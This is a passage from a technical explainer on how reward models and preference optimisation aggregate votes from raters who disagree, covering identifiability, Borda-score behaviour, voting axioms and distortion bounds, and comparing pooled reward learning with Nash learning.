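Here $v_j$ lists how much rater $j$ cares about each factor, and $w_y$ lists how much of each factor output $y$ has. The resulting table of raters by outputs is called a low-rank matrix. For 1,000 raters and 1,000 outputs, the full table has a million entries, but a model with five factors needs only about 10,000 numbers. If two raters have agreed on the outputs they both saw, the model predicts that they will tend to agree on others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) relaxes the low-rank assumption by letting each rater combine the factors through any function of their own.

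A language model constantly produces outputs that nobody has rated, so a fixed table isn't enough. Liu and colleagues describe a version that replaces the columns with the network's own list of features, $\phi(x,y)$, and the rows with known facts about the rater:

$$r_j(x,y)=v_j^{\top}\,\Theta\,\phi(x,y)$$

Now $v_j$ might contain age, country or profession, and $\Theta$ converts those facts into weights on the features of the text. With 20 facts and 4,096 features, $\Theta$ has 81,920 entries, but if it has rank two, about 8,200 numbers describe it. This model can make predictions for a new rater who hasn't voted yet, provided the facts are informative, which they may not be. When Raj tested six facts about PRISM raters against their slopes and baselines, only gender had an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in baselines.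 Slopes and baselines describe how people use a scale, so their tastes could still be more predictable.

### Two models, one set of votes

Suppose ten raters each compare the same ten pairs of answers, and each pair has a long answer and a short one. Seven raters pick the long answer in nine of the ten pairs, and the other three pick it in only one. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the reward gap between long and short is the same in every pair.

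Long answers won 66 of the 100 votes, so plain pooling puts them ahead by $\log(66/34)$, or 0.66. One best fit of Crowd-BT has $\eta_j=1$ for the seven raters, $\eta_j=0$ for the other three, and a gap of 2.2, though larger gaps with less extreme values of $\eta_j$ fit equally well. Setting $\eta_j=0$ reverses the three raters' votes, so their 27 votes for short answers count for long ones and the total becomes 90 to 10. A model with two types of rater also fits, with 70% of raters favouring long answers by 2.2 and 30% favouring short ones by 2.2.

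The table shows how often each policy would write the long answer, assuming the reference policy writes long and short answers equally often and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1.

| Model | View of the three dissenters | Long answers from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | same as everyone else | 66% |
| Sharpness, never negative | coin-tossers, ignored | 90% |
| Crowd-BT | always wrong, votes reversed | 90% |
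| Two types | a group with its own taste | 90% for one type, 10% for the other |

Crowd-BT gives dissenting raters less of what they asked for than not modelling the raters would. A developer who uses the mixture would instead try to find out which kind of answer each user wants.

We can't tell from the data which of the two models is right. Shejole and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT is itself a mixture of a reward and its exact opposite, so the two models predict the same votes for each of these ten raters. Someone has to decide whether the question has a correct answer. If the answers were solutions to an algebra problem and the short ones were wrong, reversing the votes would be sensible. But these answers give advice about necklaces, so reversing the votes would train the AI model on the opposite of what three people said they liked.

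### What a 50% win rate can hide

In that example each rater voted ten times under their own name. A single anonymous vote per rater reveals much less.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such anonymous votes can establish about a single question. They prove that the votes reveal the win rate and, unless it is 0% or 100%, neither how much of the disagreement is stable nor how many raters had no preference to report. Suppose A beats B exactly half the time. At least three very different populations could be responsible:

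| Population | A's win rate | Same pick when asked again | Would use a "no preference" button | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% | average over more votes |
| Everyone is indifferent and tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% | accept both, or ask something else |
| Half are devoted to A, half to B | 50% | 100% | 0% | personalise |

Asking raters the same question again identifies the two devoted camps, and offering a "no preference" button identifies the indifferent population. Saravanan and colleagues show that a project needs both methods to measure everything.

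Repeat votes also measure how large the stable part is. If $p_j$ is rater $j$'s chance of picking A, then

$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$$

where $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often two different raters disagree and $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. For the two devoted camps, $D_{\text{between}}$ is 50% and $D_{\text{within}}$ is zero. For the other two populations, both are 50%. The formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first apart from the rater's taste. Someone who remembers their earlier answer and sticks to it will look more committed than they are.

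Telling the three cases apart can take many votes. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could do it reliably with 512 single votes, up to 64 repeated votes and up to 64 votes with the extra button per question. Their mathematical guarantee of being right 95% of the time requires far more, about 9,000 repeated votes and 36,000 single votes for just one question in the same simulated cases.

### Choosing from three

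Comparisons of many different outputs might reveal differences between raters that comparisons of a single pair cannot. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) studies this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as relevance and style. Each rater has their own weights, and the aim is to recover the distribution of weights in the population when infinitely many raters each vote once.

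Pooled comparisons between pairs of outputs cannot, in general, be used to recover the raters' individual weights. Suppose half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights. If a rater in the first half picks A with probability $\sigma(z)$, a rater in the second half picks it with probability $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$, so the average is always 50%. Every pair of outputs is tied, as it would be if every rater were indifferent.

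The problem also arises when raters split unevenly. In any population, replacing two raters who have opposite preferences with two who choose at random leaves every win rate unchanged. If 70% of raters love long answers and 30% hate them equally strongly, the win rates are the same as if 40% loved them and 60% chose at random.

Asking raters to choose a favourite from three answers can reveal disagreement that pairwise win rates don't show. Suppose a question has a long, a medium and a short answer. If nobody cares about length, each is the favourite of a third of raters. If instead half the raters gain 2 units of reward for each step up in length and the other half lose 2, the medium answer is the favourite of only 12%, and the long and short answers get 44% each. All the pairwise win rates are 50% in both cases.

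The algebra shows why this works. For a small gap $z$, the chance of picking A from a pair is

$$\sigma(z)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{z}{4}-\tfrac{z^3}{48}+\dots$$

with no $z^2$ term. Averaging over raters therefore reveals the mean of $z$ but not the mean of $z^2$, which is what measures how far raters are spread out. If there are three options and one of them is ahead of two equal rivals by $z$, the chance of picking it is $\tfrac13+\tfrac{2z}{9}+\tfrac{z^2}{27}+\dots$, and the missing term is back.

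Chidambaram and colleagues take the full theorem from economics, where Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved it for consumers choosing between products. One choice per rater from three or more options is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, and a full ranking contains such a choice. The theorem has three other conditions:

- The averages of higher and higher powers of the weights must not grow too fast (the Carleman condition). Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy it.
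- The outputs must vary in every feature, including by small amounts around zero. If every long answer in the data is also more formal, nobody can separate a taste for length from a taste for formality.
- Which prompts and outputs a rater sees must not depend on their preferences.

The last condition easily fails outside a controlled study, because people who chat with an assistant choose their own topics, as PRISM's raters did. The theorem also assumes that within-rater noise has the Gumbel form. If raters habitually avoid the middle option for some other reason, the analysis will wrongly indicate a split in the population.

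OpenAI's 2022 assistant project collected rankings but split them into pairs for training, so the fit did not use any information that a third option could add.

Another solution is to ask each rater for enough varied comparisons that their weights can be calculated from their own choice probabilities. This requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features. A reward built on LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features would need at least 4,096 different comparisons per person, with repeats to estimate each probability.

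Pairs can also suffice if researchers assume more about the population. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that, with at least five items, exact win rates determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types in almost every case. The rare exceptions include exactly opposite types. Four items are too few because they provide only six win rates for seven unknowns (three free scores for each type, plus the share $q$). Five items provide ten win rates for nine unknowns. The theorem also requires a known win rate for every pair in a fixed set of items, whereas reward-model data usually consist of a few outputs per prompt with one or two votes on each pair.

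Chidambaram and colleagues compared training on pairs with training on triples, using simulated users who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user chose once, from two or three phrases such as "act wild and crazy". A method that sorts users into types predicted the choices of the two opposite groups with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy after training on pairs, and with 58.4% accuracy for both after training on triples. A benchmark given every user's type reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to identifying types, because a choice from three options provides more information than a choice from two.

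## What does a single reward model learn from raters who disagree?

Standard training fits one reward model to all raters' comparisons and does not try to identify different types of rater. The fitted scores converge as comparisons accumulate, but the highest-scoring output may be neither the majority's favourite nor the one with the highest average utility (how much raters value it, averaged over all of them).

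### The limit of the pooled fit

Take one prompt, and let $p(a,b)$ be the fraction of comparisons between outputs $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins, across the whole population of raters. With unlimited data, the pooled loss becomes

$$L(r)=-\sum_{a\neq b}\rho(a,b)\,p(a,b)\,\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

where $\rho(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons that go to that pair. The sum includes each pair twice, once for each possible winner. The loss is lowest when the predicted win rates come as close as possible to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence. At that point no small change to any score helps, which gives one equation for each output $a$:

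$$\sum_{b\neq a}\rho(a,b)\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}\rho(a,b)\,p(a,b)$$

The left side is $a$'s predicted win rate averaged over its opponents, and the right side is its actual win rate, both scaled by the same factor. So the fitted model matches each output's overall win rate but can be wrong about individual pairs.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example with three outputs. For ten raters it looks like this:

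| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each rater always picks the output they value more. If all pairs come up equally often and C's score is set to zero, the pooled fit gives A a score of 1.03 and B 1.17.

| Comparison | Real win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
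| B over C | 90% | 76% |

In both columns, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 65%. The pooled reward ranks B first, even though six of the ten raters like A best and A's average utility is 6, against 2.8 for B.

### Why the ranking follows the Borda score

An output's Borda score is its average win rate against the outputs it is compared with. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below them. Here the Borda scores are 60% for A, 65% for B and 25% for C, which puts the outputs in the same order as the fitted rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders match under a few conditions.

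To prove this, suppose the fit gives B a higher score than A. Because the logistic function is increasing, the fit predicts that B does better than A against any third output and wins more than half of its comparisons with A. B's predicted average is therefore higher than A's. Predicted averages equal real averages at the minimum, so B's Borda score must be higher too. If the fitted scores are equal, the Borda scores are equal by the same argument.

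The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs, and a reward function that can give any score to any output. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that a best fit exists, because without it an output that won every comparison would get an infinite score. The theorem assumes nothing about the raters, who can be noisy, divided or both.

It also concerns only the order of the outputs. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, overstates it by presenting DPO as raising each output's probability in proportion to its Borda score. With $\lambda=1$ and a reference policy that writes all three outputs equally often, DPO would make B 3.2 times as likely as C, although B's Borda score is only 2.6 times as high.

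When raters always pick the output they value more, an output's Borda score depends only on how many other outputs each rater ranks below it. The result would be the same if the six raters who value A at 10 valued it at 3.1 instead.

### Sixty per cent against forty

Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model sometimes choose the option they like less, and they do so less often when their preference is stronger. Their votes therefore carry some information about how strong their preferences are, but a reward model trained on the pooled votes can still rank the options in the wrong order.

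Suppose 60% of raters value A 2 units more than B, and 40% value B 5 units more than A. Average utility favours B by $0.4\times5-0.6\times2=0.8$. A's win rate is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-5)=0.6\times0.881+0.4\times0.007=0.531$$

With only two outputs, the fit can match this exactly. It puts A ahead by $\log(0.531/0.469)$, or about 0.12.

The reversal happens because the logistic function flattens out. A preference of 2 units raises a rater's chance of picking their favourite by 38 points, from 50% to 88%. A preference of 5 units raises it by 49 points, to 99%. The second preference is two and a half times as strong but has only 1.3 times the effect on votes. When the groups are weighted by size, the first raises A's win rate by 22.8 points and the second lowers it by 19.7. Even if the second group preferred B by 500 units, it could not lower A's win rate by more than 20 points, so A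 would still win.

If everyone's preferences were a tenth as strong (0.2 and 0.5 units), all the raters would be on the nearly straight part of the curve. B would then win 51.9% of comparisons, and the pooled reward would favour B, as average utility does. The groups are the same size in both cases, so the curvature alone causes the reversal.

Training can magnify even a small gap of 0.12. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a reference policy that writes A and B equally often, a model trained on the pooled reward writes A 78% of the time, while one trained on average utility would write it 0.03% of the time.

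To show how this could hurt people, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from richer families. Most of these users prefer other information to details about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so information about the grant gets a lower pooled reward. The richer students gain slightly, while the poorer ones lose advice they badly need. But the researchers also point out that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always a fault.

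The pooled order can also match the order of average utility even when raters disagree. Apart from some unusual distributions, this happens if raters' deviations from each output's average utility are independent draws from the same distribution. The difference between two such draws is symmetric, so neither side feels more strongly than the other. In the 60/40 population, by contrast, the minority feels much more strongly.

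Pooling can also favour a compromise. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of raters love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Average utility is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the reward model ranks it first. Its fitted reward is only about 0.01 higher, which would hardly affect a policy unless $\lambda$ were very small.

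### Is average utility the right target?

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a developer who doesn't want to maximise average utility has little alternative, at least if each output's overall score depends only on how much each type of rater values that output.

Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards does not change the votes, so a well-defined objective should not depend on such constants. Under weak conditions, the only objectives that satisfy this are affine combinations, which are weighted sums of the types' rewards plus a constant.

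A rule that scores each output by the utility of the type that likes it least can pick different winners even when the raters vote identically. Suppose the first type values A at 2 and B at 0, and the second values A at 0 and B at 5. Adding 10 to all of the first type's utilities doesn't change its votes, but the lowest utility is then 0 for A and 5 for B, so B wins. If we add 10 to the second type's utilities instead, the votes are still the same, but the lowest utility is 2 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. A weighted sum avoids this problem because the constant raises the scores of A and B by the same amount.

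This argument does not determine the weights. Giving everybody equal weight produces average utility, but a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. The argument does not apply to the Borda score, which doesn't change when constants are added but also depends on how raters value the other outputs.

DPO does not maximise average utility either. For the policy that does, the log-probability gap that DPO uses would equal the average reward gap, which is −0.8 in the 60/40 example. DPO would then predict that A wins $\sigma(-0.8)=31\%$ of comparisons. A actually wins 53.1%, so fitting the votes moves DPO away from that policy. The two would match only if averaging the raters' logistic win probabilities gave the same result as applying the logistic function to their average reward gap, which is generally not the case when raters differ.

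A better algorithm cannot solve this with the same data, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.12 would produce the same votes. No method that uses only anonymous votes can be right about both populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for raters who always pick their favourite, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends it to noisy raters.

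The error may be modest in less carefully chosen cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* includes an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and mid-length text. The pooled reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, and DPO ranked 67.4% in that order. Training on labels that all three types had agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. Pooling therefore seems to explain about four percentage points of each shortfall, so most of DPO's errors must have some other cause.

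Siththaranjan and colleagues studied conflicting rating instructions, using Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction, so that the instruction no longer depended on the prompt. They then trained reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer.

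| Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful reply in a quarter of cases. The researchers created this conflict on purpose, so the 25% is not an estimate for ordinary data. (Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each output.)

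### The other outputs in the comparison

Unlike average utility, the pooled reward depends on which comparisons a developer collects, even with unlimited data. In the ten-rater example, B has the highest pooled reward when all three pairs are equally common. With the same raters and the same preferences, A has the highest if comparisons between A and B are more than 1.5 times as common as each of the other pairs.

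The Borda theorem still holds if the developer draws both outputs in each pair independently from some fixed distribution, but common opponents then count for more in the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* has an example with two equally common types of rater:

| Output | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
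| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Y beats X in only 50.2% of comparisons, so their comparisons with Z can decide which ranks first. X beats Z 57% of the time, and Y beats Z 52% of the time. If X and Y are equally common, Y ranks first when Z makes up 2% of the sampled outputs, but X ranks first when Z makes up 4%.

Near-ties make such reversals easy, so the paper also includes calculations for 1,519 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. The researchers estimated how much different groups valued each answer, then used these estimates instead of real comparisons to compute Borda rankings for different mixes of answers. Changing the mix could change the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

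Stanford notes that data collection may oversample longer or more controversial outputs. The outputs usually come from a language model, so the model's habits also affect the result. In the Meta survey, few of the ordinary sets of answers contained a traditional one, so a secular answer's pooled score would depend mostly on how it compared with other secular answers.

### A test for whether any single reward fits

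The votes themselves can show that no single reward explains them. Convert each win rate into log-odds, $\ell(a,b)=\log[p(a,b)/(1-p(a,b))]$. If one reward explains everything, then $\ell(a,b)=r(a)-r(b)$, and the log-odds around any cycle of outputs cancel:

$$\ell(A,B)+\ell(B,C)+\ell(C,A)=0$$

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also proves the converse. If the sum is zero around every cycle, some reward fits all the win rates exactly. The result requires that chains of comparisons connect all the outputs and that no win rate is 0% or 100%.

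In the ten-rater example, the sum is $0.41+2.20-0.41=2.20$, so no reward fits. The majorities consistently rank A over B over C, but no set of scores matches their margins. The 60/40 population passes the test trivially because two outputs cannot form a cycle, so passing doesn't show that the reward reflects average utility.

Failing the test also doesn't show that raters have different tastes. Xing constructs raters who all agree that A is better than B and B is better than C, but who see B's advantage over C easily and A's advantage over either one only with difficulty. In one version, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. These rates are almost the same as for the ten raters, and the pooled fit again puts B above A.

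Xing also applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single reward was correct ($p=0.008$). This is good evidence that one score per model doesn't fit exactly, but the misfit is tiny, roughly 0.001 bits per vote after allowing for noise. The votes combine many prompts and many people, either of which could produce cycles.

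### Which voting axioms does pooling break?

Social choice theory studies how to combine people's preferences into one decision. It judges voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that when every rater prefers one output to another, the preferred output gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to reproduce the majority's ranking if the majority's choices on all the pairs form a consistent ranking and the reward model can express it.

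A reward model that can give any score to any output passes the first test if every rater has a consistent ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to a third output also prefers A to it, so A has the higher Borda score. The model fails the second test in the example with ten raters, where the majority ranking is A, B, C but the fitted ranking is B, A, C.

Actual reward models cannot give every output its own score, because they have to score text they have never seen. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can break both axioms. In their counterexample, two groups disagree about nearly everything but agree that one output is better than a near-copy of it, and the fitted reward still scores the near-copy higher. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear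 Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found a wrong value in the proof but say it can be corrected.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this using an even simpler case with only one rater. In a version with numbers added, the rater gives weight 0.1 to the first feature and 1 to the second.

| Output | First feature | Second feature | Value to the rater |
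|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The only rater prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1. B and C are almost identical, so their comparison barely affects the loss. The comparisons with A affect it far more, and A differs from the others mainly in the first feature. The fit therefore puts almost all the weight on that feature, which gives C a lower score than B even though the rater prefers C.

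Disagreement among raters has a similar effect, even without an explicit limit on the weights. When raters split over a pair, a large reward gap in either direction produces a large loss on the votes that went the other way, which stops the weights from growing. With its weights limited, the model mainly fits common or large differences and can get a small one wrong, even if all the raters agree about it.

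More flexible models don't entirely remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. But their polynomial counterexample needs more outputs as the degree rises, from 8 at degree two to 112 at degree ten. These are worst cases designed to make a model of a given size fail, so they don't show how often a large reward model overrules a unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues have some evidence from real votes that linear fits break the axioms. A method that penalises violations broke them 16% less often than an ordinary linear fit.

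The choice of comparisons can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between compared outputs are equally large and spread evenly across all directions. The fit can still contradict a consistent majority.

### What if each pair has only one label?

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why RLHF works so well even though pooling breaks such basic axioms. It argues that the usual counterexamples assume many raters per pair, whereas developers generally pay for one. It proves that if every pair of outputs has exactly one label, the pooled fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and gives the highest reward to any output that beats all the others.

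This follows from the Borda theorem. With one label per pair, every win rate is either 0% or 100%. An output that beats all the others has a Borda score of 100%, and every other output scores lower.

But in this theorem, the "majority" for each pair is the one person who labelled it. Suppose we draw a different rater at random for each pair in the ten-rater example. A, the output that most people like best, comes first only if it wins both of its comparisons, which has a probability of $0.6\times0.6=36\%$. B has the same chance of coming first, since $0.4\times0.9=36\%$. C has a 4% chance, and the other 24% of the time the labels form a cycle and all three outputs tie. With nine outputs, one that 60% of people prefer to each of the others would win all eight of its comparisons with probability $0.6^8$, or 1.7%.

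If one rater labels all three pairs, A comes first 60% of the time, because the fitted ranking matches that rater's. This setup is closer to OpenAI's 2022 project, in which one person usually ranked all the outputs for a prompt.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately. A useful reward model has to generalise to new prompts, so it can't just memorise one person's choice on each training prompt. If 60% of people prefer one style of answer to another, single labels on thousands of similar prompts will split about 60–40. A model that learns from all of them will again fit average win rates, so the Borda result applies. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", a side effect of the cost of labels. RLHF's success may be due more to the many pairs on which most people agree.

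For data with several labels per pair, Ge and colleagues propose replacing the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. If the reward model can give any score to any output, it then ranks outputs by how many rivals each one beats by a majority, which is Copeland's voting rule. This rule puts A first in the ten-rater example and satisfies both axioms. For linear rewards, they prove that majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality.

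Majority labels do not help the minority in the 60/40 example. They raise A's win rate from 53.1% to 100%, so the fitted gap in A's favour grows from 0.12 until the penalty on large scores limits it, even though B still has the higher average utility.

### Raters who exaggerate

Voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training has the same weakness. In the ten-rater example, the six people who like A best also prefer B to C. If two of them claim to prefer C to B but answer truthfully about A, B's win rate against C falls from 90% to 70%. B's Borda score then falls from 65% to 55%, and A comes first with its unchanged 60%.

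Raters can also exaggerate their preferences by always picking the option they favor. In the 60/40 example, people who prefer A by 2 units pick B 12% of the time. If they always picked A, A's win rate would rise to 60.3% and the fitted gap would more than triple, to 0.42. The minority already picks B 99% of the time, so exaggerating would gain them almost nothing.

To do this on purpose, raters must care how the model turns out and have some idea how others will vote. A paid contractor whose employer checks their agreement with other raters has little reason to try. Users who rate a public chatbot have more freedom to do it, especially if they coordinate.

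## How far can the result fall short of what users want on average?

When pooled training picks an output with lower average utility, the loss can be small or severe. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it with distortion, a ratio from voting theory. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, for the population of raters that makes this ratio largest.

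In their model, each rater values every output between 0 and 1, and picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ is the rater's utility and $\beta$ is the same for everyone. A rater picks a perfect output over a worthless one 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99.3% of the time at $\beta=5$. Raters are anonymous and may each give only one comparison. Because there are infinitely many of them, distortion measures the loss that remains after the estimates have converged. If the developer limits how far the policy may move from the reference policy, the benchmark is the best policy within the same limit.

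The 60/40 population from the previous section fits this model at $\beta=5$ if 60% of raters value A at 0.4 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The votes are the same as before, so A still wins 53.1% of comparisons and gets the higher pooled reward. But average utility is 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B, a ratio of 1.67. This ratio is larger for some other populations.

### A loss that no method can rule out

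Suppose there are 100 outputs and $\beta$ is 5. Just under 20% of raters value one output at 1 and the other 99 at 0. The rest value that output at 0 and the other 99 at 0.1.

The special output ties with every other output. Minority raters strongly prefer it, which raises their chance of picking it by 49 points, while majority raters weakly prefer the others, which lowers their chance of picking it by 12 points. These effects cancel when weighted by group size. Any two ordinary outputs also tie, because every rater values them equally. Each vote is therefore equally likely to go either way, whichever output is special.

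With one vote per rater, no method can find the special output except by luck. The votes are no more informative than coin tosses, so for any method there is some output that it chooses at most 1% of the time, and that output could be the special one. In that case, since the special output has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, the best policy has about 2.45 times the average utility of the trained one.

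With more outputs and an even weaker majority preference, the ratio approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.53 at $\beta=5$. The formula compares two slopes of the logistic curve. Weak preferences affect votes at the steepest slope, $\tfrac14$ per unit of $\beta u$. A preference of full strength affects them at the average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, which is $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$, or about 0.099. The distortion is $\tfrac14$ divided by $\ell$.

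Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that using earlier votes to decide which pair to ask about next doesn't help, because the bound still holds.

Several votes per rater might help, because a method could look for patterns within one person's answers. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still applies to any method, including pooled reward learning, that rarely chooses an output that loses to every other output by a majority. However, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of rater types under fairly mild conditions.

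A distortion of 2.53 means that no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best achievable average utility. The absolute loss may be less severe than this ratio suggests. In the example with 100 outputs, the loss is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratio reaches its limit only as both averages shrink towards zero. At $\beta=5$, the loss in this kind of population never exceeds about 0.21, however strong the majority's preference is.

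The ratio also depends on where zero is on the utility scale, which we cannot infer from votes. If everyone's utilities lay between 0.5 and 1 instead, raters with twice the sharpness would cast the same votes, but the special output would be only 1.11 times as good as the others.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, matches this lower bound. It doesn't give each output a score. It looks for a policy that no rival policy beats in expected pairwise comparison:

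$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\Big[P(\pi\succ\pi')-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random rater prefers an output from $\pi$ to one from its rival $\pi'$. Each policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. The name comes from game theory because the solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching to another policy.

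Without the penalties and with a fixed set of outputs for one prompt, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Germain Kreweras introduced the rule and Peter Fishburn later developed it. If one output beats every other by a majority, the rule always picks it. In the previous section's ten-rater example, the rule picks A, which also has the highest average utility, while the pooled reward favours B.

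If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes the outputs. Say A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The maximal lottery picks A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. Each output wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture.

Nash learning can still fail to maximise average utility. In the 60/40 population, A wins a majority, so a model trained by Nash learning without penalties always writes A, as it would under a fully optimised pooled reward. Nash learning does have a better worst-case guarantee, which Gölz and colleagues prove in a few lines.

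The policy with the highest average utility is one of the possible rivals, so a random rater must prefer the Nash policy's output at least half the time. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\beta(u-v))-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\left(\tfrac14u-\ell v\right)$$

Let $u$ be a rater's utility for the Nash policy's output and $v$ their utility for the best policy's output. Averaged over raters and outputs, the left side is at least zero. So $\ell$ times the best policy's average utility is at most $\tfrac14$ of the Nash policy's. The ratio of the best policy's average utility to the Nash policy's is therefore at most $\tfrac{1}{4\ell}$, the same factor as in the lower bound. The argument works for any limit on distance from the reference policy, as long as both players face the same limit.

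### The guarantees compared

Pooled training puts all the probability on the output with the highest Borda score if the conditions of the Borda theorem hold and there is no limit on distance from the reference policy. The table shows how far that output can fall short of what users want on average.

| $\beta$ | Perfect output picked over worthless one | Nash learning, and the least any method can guarantee | Pooled reward, no distance limit |
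|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 10.00 |

Gölz and colleagues proved the lower ends of the ranges in the last column using a population of three rater types. Their upper bound was the square of the Nash factor, which is 6.42 at $\beta=5$ and 25 at $\beta=10$. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved a bound of twice the Nash factor, which is tighter once $\beta$ exceeds about 3.8. They assume that all outputs are equally common in the comparisons, but their bound does not depend on the number of outputs, so we can extend it to unequal frequencies by treating a more common output as several identical copies.

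They also show that Copeland's rule, which training on majority labels produces, has the same upper bound on distortion and nearly the same lower bound for large $\beta$. Counting only raters' favourites is much worse, because distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$ if there are enough outputs.

All these guarantees depend on noise in the votes, which carries some information about how strongly raters feel. If raters always pick the output they value more, the Borda rule has unbounded distortion, and even the best randomised rules get worse as the number of outputs grows. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features, which makes its bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of outputs.

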